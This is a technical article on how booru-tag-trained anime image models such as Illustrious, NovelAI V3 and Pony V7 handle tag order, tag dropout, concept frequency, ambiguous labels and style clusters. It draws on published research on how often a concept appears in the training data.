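Developers disagree about the best tag order. A user's post in the forum thread *Strategy for captioning for Anima and captioning tools* lists Anima's order as quality, year and safety tags, then person count, character, series, artist and general tags. Laxhar Lab's *noobai XL 1.0* recommends starting with "masterpiece, best quality, newest", although its developers fine-tuned the model from Illustrious, whose training text had those words at the end.

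### Which tags Illustrious drops

If a model trained only on full lists, a prompt with three tags would look unlike almost anything in its training text. Developers therefore use tag dropout, which means leaving out some tags at random each time the model trains on a picture. Park and colleagues set four levels of dropout, each with its own probability:

| Chance | Tags kept | From a list of 40 |
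|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% of the list, but at least 10 | 12 |
| 20% | 40% of the list, but at least 15 | 16 |
| 10% | up to 6 | 6 |
| 4% | up to 4 | 4 |
| 36% | the full list | 40 |

On average the model gets 22 of the 40 tags, so any particular tag appears about 55% of the time. The percentages matter only for long lists, because 30% of a list exceeds 10 tags only when the list has at least 34, just above Danbooru's average in 2021. For a typical picture, the rule therefore means keeping 10, 15, 6 or 4 tags, or all of them.

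Dropout changes what a missing tag means. When trained on full tag lists, a model can learn that a picture without the tag "hat" probably has no hat, if taggers are thorough. With dropout, the tag is often missing only because the program removed it. The model learns to fill in whatever the prompt doesn't mention, so short prompts work, but omitting a tag becomes a less reliable way to keep something out of the picture.

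For that reason, Park and colleagues never drop tags for provocative content. Suppose 100 pictures have the tag "beach" and 10 of them also have "nude". If the program dropped "nude" one time in five, then on average 2 of every 92 pictures labeled "beach" without "nude" would show nudity, and a prompt that didn't mention nudity would occasionally produce it. If the tag always stays, the model can link nudity to that word alone, and users can avoid it by omitting the word or putting it in the negative prompt. Park and colleagues report that this worked but give no figures. The method also depends on taggers having applied the tag.

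Park and colleagues also keep some characters' and artists' names more often than other tags. In the 40-tag example, "bat wings" would be missing 45% of the time, usually with the character's name still present. The model then has to learn from the name alone that she has wings, so a user can get them by typing only her name. Park and colleagues write that names became much more reliable and that characters' features mixed less often. But Illustrious sometimes drew a specific character nobody had asked for. If a set of traits nearly always occurs with one character, a prompt for those traits may be enough to produce her.

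Some pictures share a trait that has no tag, such as a flaw in the image. The model would normally link that trait to whichever words accompany those pictures. Park and colleagues added random strings of letters and numbers to the training text so that the model could link the flaw to a string instead. They call these strings quasi-register tokens, after the extra "register" slots that other researchers added to vision models. Users don't type these strings in their prompts, so the flaw should appear less often in generated images.

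Illustrious accidentally learned to store information about composition in padding, the meaningless filler that the training program adds to short texts so that every text in a batch is the same length. When a two-word prompt comes with a lot of padding, guidance exaggerates that information along with the words, which makes the picture worse. Park and colleagues recommend that future developers exclude padding from the training calculation.

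They also reworded some tags, replacing "1girl, 1boy" with phrases such as "one girl, single women". This helps the model respond to people who don't know Danbooru's notation. The wording is careless, since "single women" can mean unmarried women, but a few such errors probably matter little among millions of texts.

Illustrious v0.1, the first public version, had neither the dropout levels nor the random strings. Both began with v1.0, and v1.1 added sentences to the tags. Park and colleagues also changed the dataset, resolution and batch size between versions, so comparing them doesn't show how much any one part of the recipe helped.

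### Fitting the encoder

CLIP accepts at most 75 tokens of text, each a word or part of a word, plus a start token and an end token. "Looking at viewer" takes at least three tokens, and the comma after it takes another, so an average Danbooru tag list can easily exceed this limit.

NovelAI's 2022 post describes a way around CLIP's token limit. The program pads each text to a multiple of 75 tokens, up to 225, and cuts off anything beyond that. It splits the text into pieces of 75, runs CLIP on each piece separately, and joins the resulting vectors. The first piece therefore has no effect on the vectors for tags in the second, and the image network has to connect the two. NovelAI trained on texts of varied lengths so that the model could handle both long and short prompts. If a developer used Illustrious's tag order with the same cutoff, a text longer than 225 tokens would lose its year, quality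 word and artist first.

Long lists also make it harder to tell which color belongs to which object. When NovelAI tested the prompt "Hatsune Miku, Red Dress", the red tended to spread from the dress to the singer's hair and eyes until a certain point in training. The problem was worse with vectors from CLIP's last layer than with those from the layer before it, so NovelAI used the earlier layer.

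### Weights and noise in NovelAI V3

A developer can also change how much the model learns from a picture without changing its text. For V3, Ossa and colleagues counted how often each tag occurred within its class. They scaled down the training error for pictures whose tags were overly common in their class, and sometimes scaled it up for pictures with rare tags. A larger error changes the model more, so the model learned more from each picture with a rare tag. They don't give the formula or a comparison with unweighted training.

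Some words had little effect for a reason unrelated to tagging. SDXL was never trained on pure noise, so even its noisiest training pictures kept a trace of their average color. The model learned to take overall brightness from that trace, but image generation starts from noise that averages to a medium tone. A prompt for a "completely black" picture therefore gave a medium-bright one. Ossa and colleagues extended the training to pure noise, where only the text can indicate the average color, and V3 could then draw a black picture.

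"Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3" reports that V3 works best at classifier-free guidance (CFG) scales of 3.5 to 5, compared with the usual 7.5 for SDXL, and suggests that better labels are the reason. Accurate labels would reduce the need to strengthen the prompt's effect on the image. But V3 also had a different training target and noise schedule, and either could have changed the best setting.

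### Helping users write the same kind of text

Few people want to type 30 tags to match the training text. The developers of *SanaeXL anime V1.0*, a tag-trained model, recommend a program that expands a character's name into a fuller list of tags, because ordinary users find it hard to supply all the necessary ones. NovelAI's website suggests tags as the user types and marks how well the model has learned each one.

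*S2SRec2*, a tag-completion model trained on 13.5 million booru posts, in effect reverses tag dropout. During training, a program removed 20% to 60% of a picture's tags and the model had to predict them. Given "1girl, solo, school_uniform", it might add "ribbon", "upper_body", "red_hair" and "serafuku", the Japanese sailor-style uniform. The added tags make the user's prompt more effective, but they reflect what booru users usually draw and tag.

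### The main tag-trained models

The table lists some of the main models trained mostly on booru tags. The sizes for Animagine, Kohaku and Illustrious come from Park and colleagues, NoobAI's from ThetaCursed, and Anima's from ComfyUI Wiki.

| Model | Year | Built on | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI Diffusion V3 | 2023 | SDXL | about 6 million |
| Animagine XL 3.1 | 2024 | SDXL | 2.1 million |
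| Kohaku XL Zeta | 2024 | SDXL | 8.4 million |
| Illustrious v0.1 | 2024 | SDXL | 7.5 million |
| NoobAI-XL 1.0 | 2024 | Illustrious v0.1 | about 12.7 million |
| Anima | 2026 | Cosmos-Predict2 | several million anime images and about 800,000 others |

These totals aren't directly comparable. NoobAI's figure combines Danbooru with e621, which has its own tagging rules. The dataset for later versions of Illustrious grew to 20 million images, about twice as many as Danbooru held in late 2025, but that total includes computer-generated pictures and higher-resolution duplicates that Park and colleagues added.

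NoobAI's developers started from the early release of Illustrious, before Park and colleagues introduced dropout levels and random strings. Advice based on the full Illustrious recipe may therefore not apply to NoobAI, even though the two models share most of their vocabulary.

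## Why frequently labelled concepts are learned and rare ones are not

Park and colleagues report that Illustrious draws "stained glass" and "sword" accurately but struggles with "covering wound with left hand". They attribute this to a shortage of training data for such specific actions. Several studies have measured how much a model's response to a word depends on the number of training images paired with it. Most of them tested models trained on web captions, so the results may not fully apply to tags.

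### Counting concepts in web captions

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, collected 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests of image models. Some were the names of classes, such as "goldfish" or "brushing teeth". Others were nouns from longer texts, so "A man is wearing a hat" supplied "man" and "hat". The researchers then counted each concept's training pictures in three ways:

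- **In captions:** a program reduced every word to its dictionary form and looked up the captions that contained the concept. For a concept of several words, the caption had to contain all of them.
- **In images:** an auto-tagger called RAM++ checked every picture for the concepts. The researchers set a high threshold of 0.7, because they preferred missing some pictures to counting wrong ones.
- **In both together:** they kept only the pairs in which the caption and the picture both contained the concept.

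The main results use the combined count because captions and pictures often don't match. In 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset, the caption and the picture had no concept in common.

The study covered 10 CLIP models, trained on four datasets of 3 million to 400 million pairs, and 24 image generators. The CLIP models had to choose the right name for a picture or match pictures with captions. Their scores rose by roughly the same amount each time the count grew tenfold:

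score = a + b · log₁₀(n)

In the formula score = a + b log₁₀(n), n is the number of training pictures with the concept, a is the score at n = 1, and b is the gain from a tenfold increase in n. Going from 100 pictures to 1,000 raises the logarithm from 2 to 3, so the score rises by b. Going from 100,000 to 1,000,000 raises the logarithm from 5 to 6, so the score also rises by b, but this takes 900,000 more pictures instead of 900.

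The table gives the average accuracy of one CLIP network, ViT-B/16, after training on three of the datasets.

| Matching training pictures | Conceptual Captions (3 million pairs) | Conceptual 12M | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 16.5% | 51.8% |
| 1–10 | 12.0% | 25.6% | 52.1% |
| 10–100 | 17.2% | 32.1% | 57.1% |
| 100–1,000 | 27.5% | 45.7% | 61.3% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 39.2% | 57.1% | 70.7% |

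From the second row down, each tenfold increase in pictures adds an average of about 9 points in the smallest dataset, 10 in the middle one and 6 in the largest. The network also scored much higher with the same number of pictures of a concept when the whole dataset was larger. With 100 to 1,000 pictures, it scored 27.5% after training on Conceptual Captions and 61.3% after training on LAION-400M. How much a given number of pictures helps therefore depends on what else the model has learned, presumably because a network that has seen many birds needs fewer pictures to learn a new kind.

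The evidence for image generators is weaker. The main result for the 24 generators uses an automatic aesthetic score, which rates how attractive a picture looks and can be high even if the picture shows the wrong thing. Human ratings from an earlier benchmark gave inconsistent trends, so Udandarao and colleagues ran a small study. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 for headshots of 360 people named in the captions, and six volunteers scored the results against real photographs. These scores again rose with the logarithm of the number of times a name appeared in the captions.

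They also generated pictures of 25 very common and 25 very rare concepts, then searched a gallery of real photographs for the closest match to each picture. With SDXL, the closest photograph showed the right concept 13 percentage points less often for rare concepts than for common ones.

### Synonyms split the count

Counting only the captions that contain "sneaker" misses pictures labelled "running shoes". In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for other names for each concept and searched the captions for all of them. Searching for "tiger" also finds tiger sharks and Tiger Woods, so they used another language model to remove captions that weren't about the concept. With these corrected counts, the models were still more accurate on concepts that appeared more often.

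The researchers also used the counts to improve accuracy without further training. They replaced each concept's name in the prompt with its most common synonym in LAION's captions. For example, they used "ATM" instead of "cash machine" because "ATM" is about ten times as common. This raised average accuracy over eight tests from 62.6% to 66.0%. The rarest fifth of concepts gained about twice as much as the rest.

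Synonyms can help image generators too. When Parashar and colleagues asked for a "thorn apple", a flowering plant, SDXL drew an apple with thorns and DALL-E 3 drew a flower with added thorns. Both models drew the plant correctly when the prompt used the name "datura", so they had learned what it looks like, but mainly under that name.

Sometimes the text encoder connects two names on its own. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) studied how many pictures of a person Stable Diffusion needs to draw a likeness. They found only 172 pictures of the actor Thandiwe Newton under that spelling, yet the model drew her far better than other celebrities with similar counts. Another 12,177 pictures were labelled "Thandie Newton", and the encoder gave the two spellings very similar vectors. "Datura" and "thorn apple" have no similarity in spelling that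 could help the encoder connect them in the same way.

Danbooru's aliases prevent this kind of split, but only on the site. When someone types "forelocks" into an image generator, the model receives that word unless the software changes it to "sidelocks".

### Common and rare tags

None of these researchers tested a model trained on booru tags. If the formula does apply to such models, each new picture helps a rare tag more than a common one. In June 2024, 3.9 million Danbooru pictures had the tag "long hair". Another 3.9 million would double that number and raise the score by 0.3b, since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3. For a tag on 1,000 pictures, another 1,000 would raise the score by the same amount.

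Adding missing tags to old pictures could help as much as drawing new ones. If Branwen's 10% guess for the rarer tags is right, adding all the missing ones would multiply n at least tenfold and raise the score by b or more.

Park and colleagues found that large training batches help a model learn sparse tags. Suppose a tag is on 1,000 of 7.5 million pictures. With random batches of 192 pictures, the size they used for Illustrious v0.1, the tag turns up in about one batch in 40. With batches of 512, it turns up in about one in 15. The tag appears equally often in total, but there are fewer updates from unrelated pictures in between. That may be why Park and colleagues saw less forgetting of characters with larger batches, although they give no figures. For fine-tuning on a few new concepts, they suggest small batches because the model learns faster.

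Developers can't easily even out the counts. Parashar and colleagues looked at MetaCLIP, a version of CLIP whose developers searched the web for 500,000 phrases and kept at most 20,000 pictures for each. The phrases still averaged only about 1,200 pictures, and more than half had fewer than 50. The limit removes pictures of common concepts but adds none of rare ones. NovelAI's method of giving pictures with rare tags more weight in training doesn't add any either.

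How well a model writes text inside a picture also depends on frequency. According to Park and colleagues, anime models can sometimes write "Merry Christmas" or "Happy New Year" correctly because the phrases are common in the training pictures, but full sentences remain difficult.

NovelAI shows a circle beside each tag it suggests, and a more opaque circle means that the model has learned the tag better. This gives users a rough guide to which tags will work. The company doesn't explain in its guide how it measures learning. If it only counts the pictures with each tag, the rating misses differences in how varied or clear those pictures are. Each circle rates a single tag, so users can't tell from the circles whether two well-learned tags will work together.

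### Words that were never tags

Users can also type words that no tagger used. The model still generates an image, and the result depends on what it learned elsewhere.

A fine-tuned model may still respond to some words that are missing from its tags because the general model underneath had learned them. Illustrious, for example, may respond to words that SDXL had learned and Danbooru lacks, although further training can weaken what SDXL learned. Otherwise, the response depends on which familiar words the encoder places nearby. A close synonym of a common tag may work well, but an unfamiliar phrase made of familiar words can lead the model to draw each word literally, as happened with "thorn apple".

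The evidence on such words is indirect. After training on LAION-400M, the CLIP network in the table scored 51.8% on concepts with a count of zero, almost the same as on concepts with 1 to 10 pictures. Udandarao and colleagues warn that a count of zero is unreliable, because their strict auto-tagger missed some pictures. The test also involved choosing a name from a list, which is easier than drawing the thing. After training on Conceptual Captions, the same network scored only 4.3%, so a model needs broad knowledge before it can interpret a word it has rarely or never seen.

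Some tools avoid unfamiliar words by translating a user's own wording into tags before the model sees it.

### Whether frequency is the cause

Common concepts differ from rare ones in other ways that could produce the same pattern. For example, the training data may contain more pictures for them that closely resemble the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues looked at a model trained on a LAION dataset of 200 million pictures after the 50 million most similar to the test pictures had been removed. Its scores were much lower, but they still rose with the logarithm of each concept's count. The pattern also held for a model trained on 30 million synthetic pictures with a different mix of concepts.

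These checks rule out some explanations, but they don't vary the number of pictures of one concept while keeping everything else the same. Verma and colleagues describe that as the ideal experiment, but estimate that it would cost $10 million for a concept with 100,000 pictures because it requires training the whole model several times.

The researchers compared people and artists who already had different numbers of pictures in the training data. They generated 1,000 pictures for each name and measured how closely the results resembled the real person or the artist's style. They then used a program to look for the number of training pictures at which the resemblance jumped.

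| Group | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities' faces | 364 pictures | 527 |
| Politicians' faces | 234 | 369 |
| Modern art styles | 198 | 241 |
| Classical art styles | 112 | 185 |

In a separate check, 15 people rated pictures of 40 celebrities, and their ratings agreed well with the automatic scores. A sudden jump could be consistent with the gradual rise that Udandarao and colleagues found. A model may need a similar number of pictures to learn each celebrity's face, but very different numbers to learn a goldfish and a rare bird. Averaged over thousands of such concepts, their separate jumps would look like a gradual rise.

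The model produced poor likenesses of some people even though it had plenty of pictures of them. Cacee Cobb had 706, well above the threshold for celebrities, but only 6 showed her alone. Verma and colleagues suggest that other people in a picture make it harder for the model to connect the name with the right face. This may also explain why politicians need fewer pictures than celebrities, since among people with fewer than 1,000 pictures, politicians had about twice as many pictures showing them alone as celebrities did. If the same is true of anime characters, those who usually appear in groups will need more pictures than those who usually appear alone.

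The variety of the training pictures matters as well as their number. *Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) describes an experiment that varied how similar the pictures were while keeping their number at 120. When a model was fine-tuned on very similar pictures, the new concept was more likely to crowd out other concepts in the same prompt.

To give LongCat-Image, a general image generator, more rare pictures to learn from, its developers trained small adapters on limited samples of unusual combinations and styles, used them to generate more pictures, and mixed a small share of these into the main model's training data (*LongCat-Image Technical Report*, 2025). They report better results on rare categories. This supports the view that the number of examples itself matters, though the synthetic pictures may also have been clearer than typical web pictures. The result also shows that a few examples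 can be enough when a developer trains an adapter on them separately, whereas the thresholds that Verma and colleagues found apply to concepts mixed in among billions of other pictures.

### Putting known parts together

A model may still handle a rare combination of concepts if it has learned each one. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP on photographs of objects that had appeared separately in its training data but never together. CLIP found the right photograph for a caption about as well with these combinations as with familiar ones.

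They could predict CLIP's score from the geometric mean of the objects' counts. For two objects, this is:

average count = √(n₁ · n₂)

If one object has 100 training pictures and another has 1,000,000, their geometric mean is 10,000. Adding 900 pictures of the rare object multiplies that mean by about 3.2. Getting the same increase from the common object would take 9 million more pictures. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore recommend balancing the number of pictures of each object, since the rarest one limits how well the model handles the combination.

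By this reasoning, a model should be able to draw a sword in front of stained glass even if no artist had ever drawn the two together. "Covering wound with left hand" requires more, because the model has to arrange the parts in a particular way. Wiedemer and colleagues tested only objects, and they expect that assigning attributes to several objects at once will be harder to predict. They also didn't test any image generators.

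Other researchers report that generators often fail with unusual combinations. *RADIANCE* (2026) gives the example of a dolphin with thorns. The model can draw dolphins and thorns separately, but ordinary dolphins are so common in its training data that it tends to leave the thorns out. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with "a toad cheerleading". These findings and the CLIP findings may both be right, because CLIP only has to recognize a photograph that already contains both objects, while a generator has to change how it usually draws a dolphin.

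Training captions may contribute to the problem by describing too little. *ConceptMix* (2024) checked a sample of 1,000 LAION captions for eight kinds of information, including color, number, size and style. Captions that mentioned an object covered only 2.75 of these on average, and the generators of the time struggled with prompts that combined several. Danbooru's long tag lists give a model many more combinations to learn from, at least for the traits that taggers record.

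### What newer data and models change

The gap in accuracy between common and rare concepts has narrowed. Udandarao and colleagues collected pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts in their study, including eggnog and the wormsnake. The largest of OpenAI's original CLIP models they tested scored 75.5% on ImageNet, a standard test of mostly familiar objects, but only 45.3% on the rare concepts, a gap of 30 points. The best model they tested scored 83.4% and 71.9%, a gap of under 12 points.

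Fuller descriptions may make a model's accuracy on a concept depend less on how often the concept appears in the training data. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models on the same pictures with different amounts of text. Accuracy depended less on frequency when the text combined a picture's title, description and tags, and also when the model had more training data.

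Rare concepts gain the most at the largest scale. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* that scores on many common Western-centered tests level off at 100 billion examples, while scores on tests of cultural diversity keep improving. They also warn that filtering web data for quality can remove some of its cultural diversity. A developer who deletes crude or badly described pictures may therefore also lose rare concepts.

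Frequency still matters in newer systems. *GuessBench* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could identify what people had built in Minecraft. Its accuracy rose with how common the answer was in a large collection of text, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.85. Those correlations use averages for groups of words, so they are higher than they would be for single words. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) similarly finds that language models recall facts better when the model is larger and the topic is more frequent.

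The latest image generators also have plenty of room for improvement. *GenOlympiad* (October 2026) tested them on tasks including counterfactual scenes and knowledge of the world. Google's Nano Banana Pro had the best strict score, 23.9, while the older Nano Banana scored 5.5. GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9 with the original prompts and 33.0 after the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote them. The image model could evidently draw more than it did from the original prompts, although the language model had probably also worked out some of the answers in advance.

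Rewriting a prompt can't tell an image model what something looks like if the model never learned it. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) makes this point about recent people and products, little-known cultural symbols and unusual typefaces, and proposes that the system search for information about them before generating an image. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) describes a search agent that finds reference pictures and passes them to the generator, so the generator doesn't need to have learned what the subject looks like. This helped Nano Banana Pro get fine details right.

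Finding the right picture can also be difficult. According to *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026), the harder part for a newly introduced subject is telling it apart from similar ones and getting a clean picture of it alone. In the *Gen-Searcher* tests, Qwen-Image sometimes got details wrong even when given the correct information, especially in pictures with several characters.

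## When a label carries more than its dictionary meaning

A model can learn a word from thousands of pictures and still draw something the user didn't mean. This happened in the first public version of Illustrious with "doctor", which its training tags used for both a profession and a particular character. Park and colleagues report that one concept completely overlapped the other. Their test prompt also contained "1boy", so the poor result may partly reflect the shortage of male characters on Danbooru.

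### How context selects a meaning

Suppose an archive has 10,000 pictures tagged "doctor", of which 9,000 show the character and 1,000 show physicians. A model that has learned these proportions will draw a physician for the prompt "doctor" about 10% of the time.

Now the user adds "stethoscope". Suppose that tag is on 0.5% of the character's pictures, which makes 45, and on 60% of the physicians' pictures, which makes 600. Of the 645 pictures with both tags, 600 show physicians, so their share rises from 10% to about 93%. The same result comes from multiplying the odds:

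odds of a physician = (1,000 / 9,000) × (0.60 / 0.005) ≈ 13.3 to 1

The second fraction shows how much an added word helps. "Stethoscope" is 120 times as common on the physicians' pictures as on the character's. If "coat" were on 80% of the physicians' pictures and 40% of the character's, adding it would only double the odds of a physician, and the physicians' share would rise to 18%. One drawback is that a user who adds "stethoscope" to get a physician will usually get a stethoscope too.

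If taggers apply "doctor" less reliably to physicians than to the character, guidance can make the rarer meaning even rarer, as it did with the overcast beaches.

When a word can also be a name, general-purpose models too may draw either meaning. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 image generators with one-word prompts, each a word with several meanings. Each model made 50 pictures per word, and crowd workers marked which meanings they saw. The table gives some of the results for words that can also be names, averaged over the models.

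| Prompt | Name | Other meanings |
|---|---|---|
| stitch | the cartoon character Stitch, 63.6% | sewing, 18.0% |
| bill | a person named Bill, 69.1% | banknote, 23.3%; bill to pay, 2.5%; bird's bill, 0.4% |
| bat | Batman, 38.5% | animal, 87.3%; baseball bat, 0% |
| bug | Volkswagen Beetle, 10.9% | insect, 90.2% |
| jelly | a person named Jelly, 0.2% | dessert, 93.8% |

Kaskov and colleagues describe a strong bias toward proper names, but "bug" and "jelly" don't fit that description. More likely, the model draws whichever meaning had the most training pictures, though the researchers didn't count the training captions. The figures for "bat" add up to more than 100% because some pictures contained both Batman and the animal. Across all 171 words, about 5% of pictures showed two meanings.

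They also tested whether more context helps. For 37 meanings of 17 words, they started with a Russian word that had only one meaning and translated it into English, where it became ambiguous. The generator drew the wrong meaning 50% of the time. When a language model first expanded the Russian word into a fuller description, the rate fell to 22%. The effect varied widely between words. Pictures for the Russian word for a junk, the sailing ship, went from always wrong to always right. Those for a table of figures were still wrong every time, and those for a fingernail, which had always been right, were now wrong 34% of the time.

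### Names with a qualifier

Booru users solve this more directly by putting the distinction in the tag. "Nozomi (blue archive)" means only the Nozomi from the game *Blue Archive*. Qualifiers also work for things that aren't characters. The guide to motimalu's *Kirazuri (Anima) 3.0*, a 2026 fine-tune of Anima, lists "oil painting (medium)" for pictures made in oils, which distinguishes them from pictures that show an oil painting.

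A qualified name helps a model only if taggers used it consistently before somebody copied the archive. Users also need to know that the qualified name exists. Someone who has never heard of the character has no reason to suspect that "doctor" needs a qualifier.

Park and colleagues dealt with "doctor" by adding computer-generated pictures with new captions to the training data. They show a later picture that matches the prompt, but they give no success rate and also changed other parts of the dataset.

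With an open model, users can also choose a word's meaning after training. *Follow the Flow* (2025) describes a method that replaces the vector for an ambiguous word such as "bow" with one computed separately for the intended meaning. An automatic judge found the chosen meaning in 95% of the pictures. The test covered only a few words, each with two meanings. The user also has to specify the meaning, so the method doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed the ambiguity.

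### Traits that always appear together

A word with a single meaning can still bring unwanted things into a picture. Suppose all 500 of an artist's pictures show forests, and every one is tagged with both the artist's name and "forest". The training error can be equally low whether the network links the trees to the name, to "forest", or partly to each. Tag dropout then favors linking them to the name, for the same reason that it ties Remilia's bat wings to her name. A user who asks for a city by this artist may get a city full of trees.

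Developers often want this effect for characters. But including Remilia's name in a prompt also adds her usual clothes, and a user who wants her in something else has to counteract that association. Danbooru's "(cosplay)" tags help because they label pictures of one character dressed as another, so the model can learn the costume separately from the character who usually wears it. One of Park and colleagues' sample prompts uses "hatsune miku (cosplay)" to put the singer Otonose Kanade in Hatsune Miku's outfit. The approach depends on artists having drawn enough such pictures, which is likely for Miku but unlikely for a minor character.

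Models trained on web captions learn similar associations. According to *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025), the prompt "a duck" almost always produces an image with water, and "a polar bear" produces one with snow. In a picture of a howling wolf, the word "howling" influenced the moon as well as the wolf's mouth. When the prompt was "a woman writing with a dart", the model couldn't replace the pen with the dart. Words can become associated with a gender in the same way.

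Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how much such pairings matter to CLIP. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

If two words each appear in 1% of captions, chance alone would put them together in 0.01%. If they appear together in 0.5%, that is 50 times the rate expected by chance, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is high. The formula divides by each word's own frequency to separate the effect of the pairing from the effect of rarity, so two common words that rarely appear together get a low score.

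The researchers generated pictures of 200,000 pairs of objects and tested whether CLIP could identify one of the two objects. Its accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. Part of that gap could come from the image generator, which may draw unusual pairs less clearly, but the gap was still 10 points when the researchers pasted small pictures of objects into real photographs. CLIP therefore recognizes even a familiar object less well when the object appears in an unusual combination. The gap was only slightly smaller in larger versions of CLIP, falling from 14.8 points in the smallest to 13.4 in the largest.

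These results are correlations, and they concern recognizing objects. *Dominant vs. Dominated* reports a controlled fine-tuning experiment on drawing them. The researchers had noticed that the prompt "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster" usually produced a castle and no coaster. Photographs of the castle look much alike, whereas coasters come in many shapes and designs, so the researchers varied how similar a new concept's training pictures were. They then prompted the model for each concept together with something else, such as a fountain.

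An automatic judge answered five yes-or-no questions about each of the two things, and the researchers combined the answers:

dominance = 100 × (yes answers for the new concept / 5) × (no answers for the other thing / 5)

If the judge gave five yeses for the castle and four noes for the fountain, the score would be 80. The rise in scores with more uniform pictures was statistically significant in five of six tests. The result was the same for the Minions (yellow cartoon characters) and for Van Gogh's style. This is good evidence that uniform pictures can make a concept crowd out the rest of a prompt, at least in fine-tuning. A character whom everyone draws in the same outfit and pose poses a similar risk.

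### Artist names and style clusters

An artist's name in a prompt can convey the artist's favorite subjects as well as a style. AstraliteHeart, who develops the Pony Diffusion models for drawing ponies, furry characters and anime, left artists' names out of the training text so that users couldn't copy individual styles. In *Towards Pony Diffusion V7*, AstraliteHeart acknowledges that this put the models at a disadvantage, because a name improves a picture's quality and also steers its theme, since people who want ponies tend to name a well-known pony artist.

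Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2025), in *The Cow of Rembrandt*, looked for this mixing in SDXL. They made 16,000 prompts by combining 80 objects, 50 artists or movements and four ways of wording the request. For each picture, they mapped which areas the object's name influenced and which the style words influenced, then measured the overlap. On average, these areas overlapped less than the areas for other pairs of words in the prompt. The object's name mostly affected the object, and the style words mostly affected the background and texture.

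Rembrandt was the only artist whose name overlapped with the object more than usual. The prompt "A cow with Rembrandt style" produced a cow wearing clothes, and the artist's name had influenced the clothing. A carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mostly painted women, appeared with a woman beside it. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that when a subject appears often enough in an artist's work, the model may treat it as part of the style. They didn't count how often extra subjects appeared, so it's unclear how common this is. Measuring overlap can also miss extra subjects, because an artist's name could add a woman in an empty corner without overlapping the carrot.

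For Pony V7, AstraliteHeart replaced artists' names with style clusters, which are numbered tags that each stand for a group of similar-looking pictures. The V7 guide, *Captioning and prompting primer for V7*, describes how they came about:

1. The developer trained a network to recognize which artist had made a picture.
2. The network turned every training picture into a list of numbers, with similar styles getting similar numbers.
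3. A program grouped the pictures into 2,048 clusters by these numbers, and the developer removed those without enough diversity, leaving about 1,800.
4. Each caption received the tag of the nearest cluster, such as "style_cluster_430".

One artist's pictures can fall into several clusters, so the tags can distinguish an early style from a late one. But the first step may bring subject matter back in, because a network can often recognize an artist by a favorite character as easily as by brushwork. The guide doesn't mention any safeguard against this. A cluster could therefore stand for soft shading in pictures that are mostly of foxes. AstraliteHeart's earlier plan included asking people whether two pictures shared a style, which might have caught such cases.

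### Prompt locking in Pony V7

The style clusters also had limited effect for another reason. In *Long path to V7 and beyond*, the developer reports that some words in a prompt forced a style that nothing else could change. The clearest case was "portrait", which produced a photographic look no matter how strong the style tags were. The developer calls this "prompt locking", for want of a better name, and says it also kept Pony's quality tags from having their usual effect.

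Earlier Pony models used CLIP text encoders and combined style and content more easily than V7. If a model had been trained on images of a character and on plenty of anime, it could usually draw that character in anime style, even if no training image showed the combination. V7, a fine-tune of the general model AuraFlow, uses a T5 encoder and often failed to combine the two. The developer had switched to T5 because CLIP can't encode many important parts of a text. T5 covered the range of subjects that V7 needed, so missing vocabulary didn't cause these failures.

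The developer ran many experiments, including checks on whether the problem came from how T5 splits text into tokens or from the variety of the captions. None made a significant difference. Adding separate encoders for style and quality didn't help much unless it happened very early in training. The working theory is that V7 hasn't learned well enough which parts of a prompt describe content and which describe style. T5, too little training and problems with the data may all contribute, but the developer says there is no definitive answer. The developer also thinks the problem may be a basic limitation of the architecture, because Chroma, a model based on Flux, has a similar one.

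The training data may help explain why "portrait" favored photographs. The V7 guide gives "portrait" as an example of a word that can come to imply "35mm, studio light" even when the prompt mentions neither. AuraFlow also focused on realistic pictures. If most of the portraits in its training data were photographs, V7 started with that link, and its training had to weaken it. This would not explain why the style tags were too weak to change the result.

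### Whether T5 is to blame

V7 differed from earlier Pony models in its encoder, base model, captions and much larger dataset, so comparing them can't show which change caused the locking. Chroma's similar trouble is weak evidence that T5 caused it, because Chroma and V7 share other features.

Some research suggests how T5 could contribute. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small models from scratch to draw two colored shapes in a given arrangement, such as a red square above a blue circle. Some models used T5, while others gave each word a fixed random vector plus a signal for its position in the sentence. Both kinds learned the task almost perfectly, but in different ways. With random vectors, the image network read the arrangement and the shapes from separate words. With T5, which had already mixed this information,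 the network could read all of it from a single word's vector. Adding one filler word to the prompt made the T5 model's accuracy collapse.

An encoder that blends words could plausibly make it harder to change the style while keeping the content. V7 is similarly fragile. According to the guide, small changes to a good prompt sometimes make the picture much worse. But the experiment tested positions rather than styles, and it didn't include CLIP.

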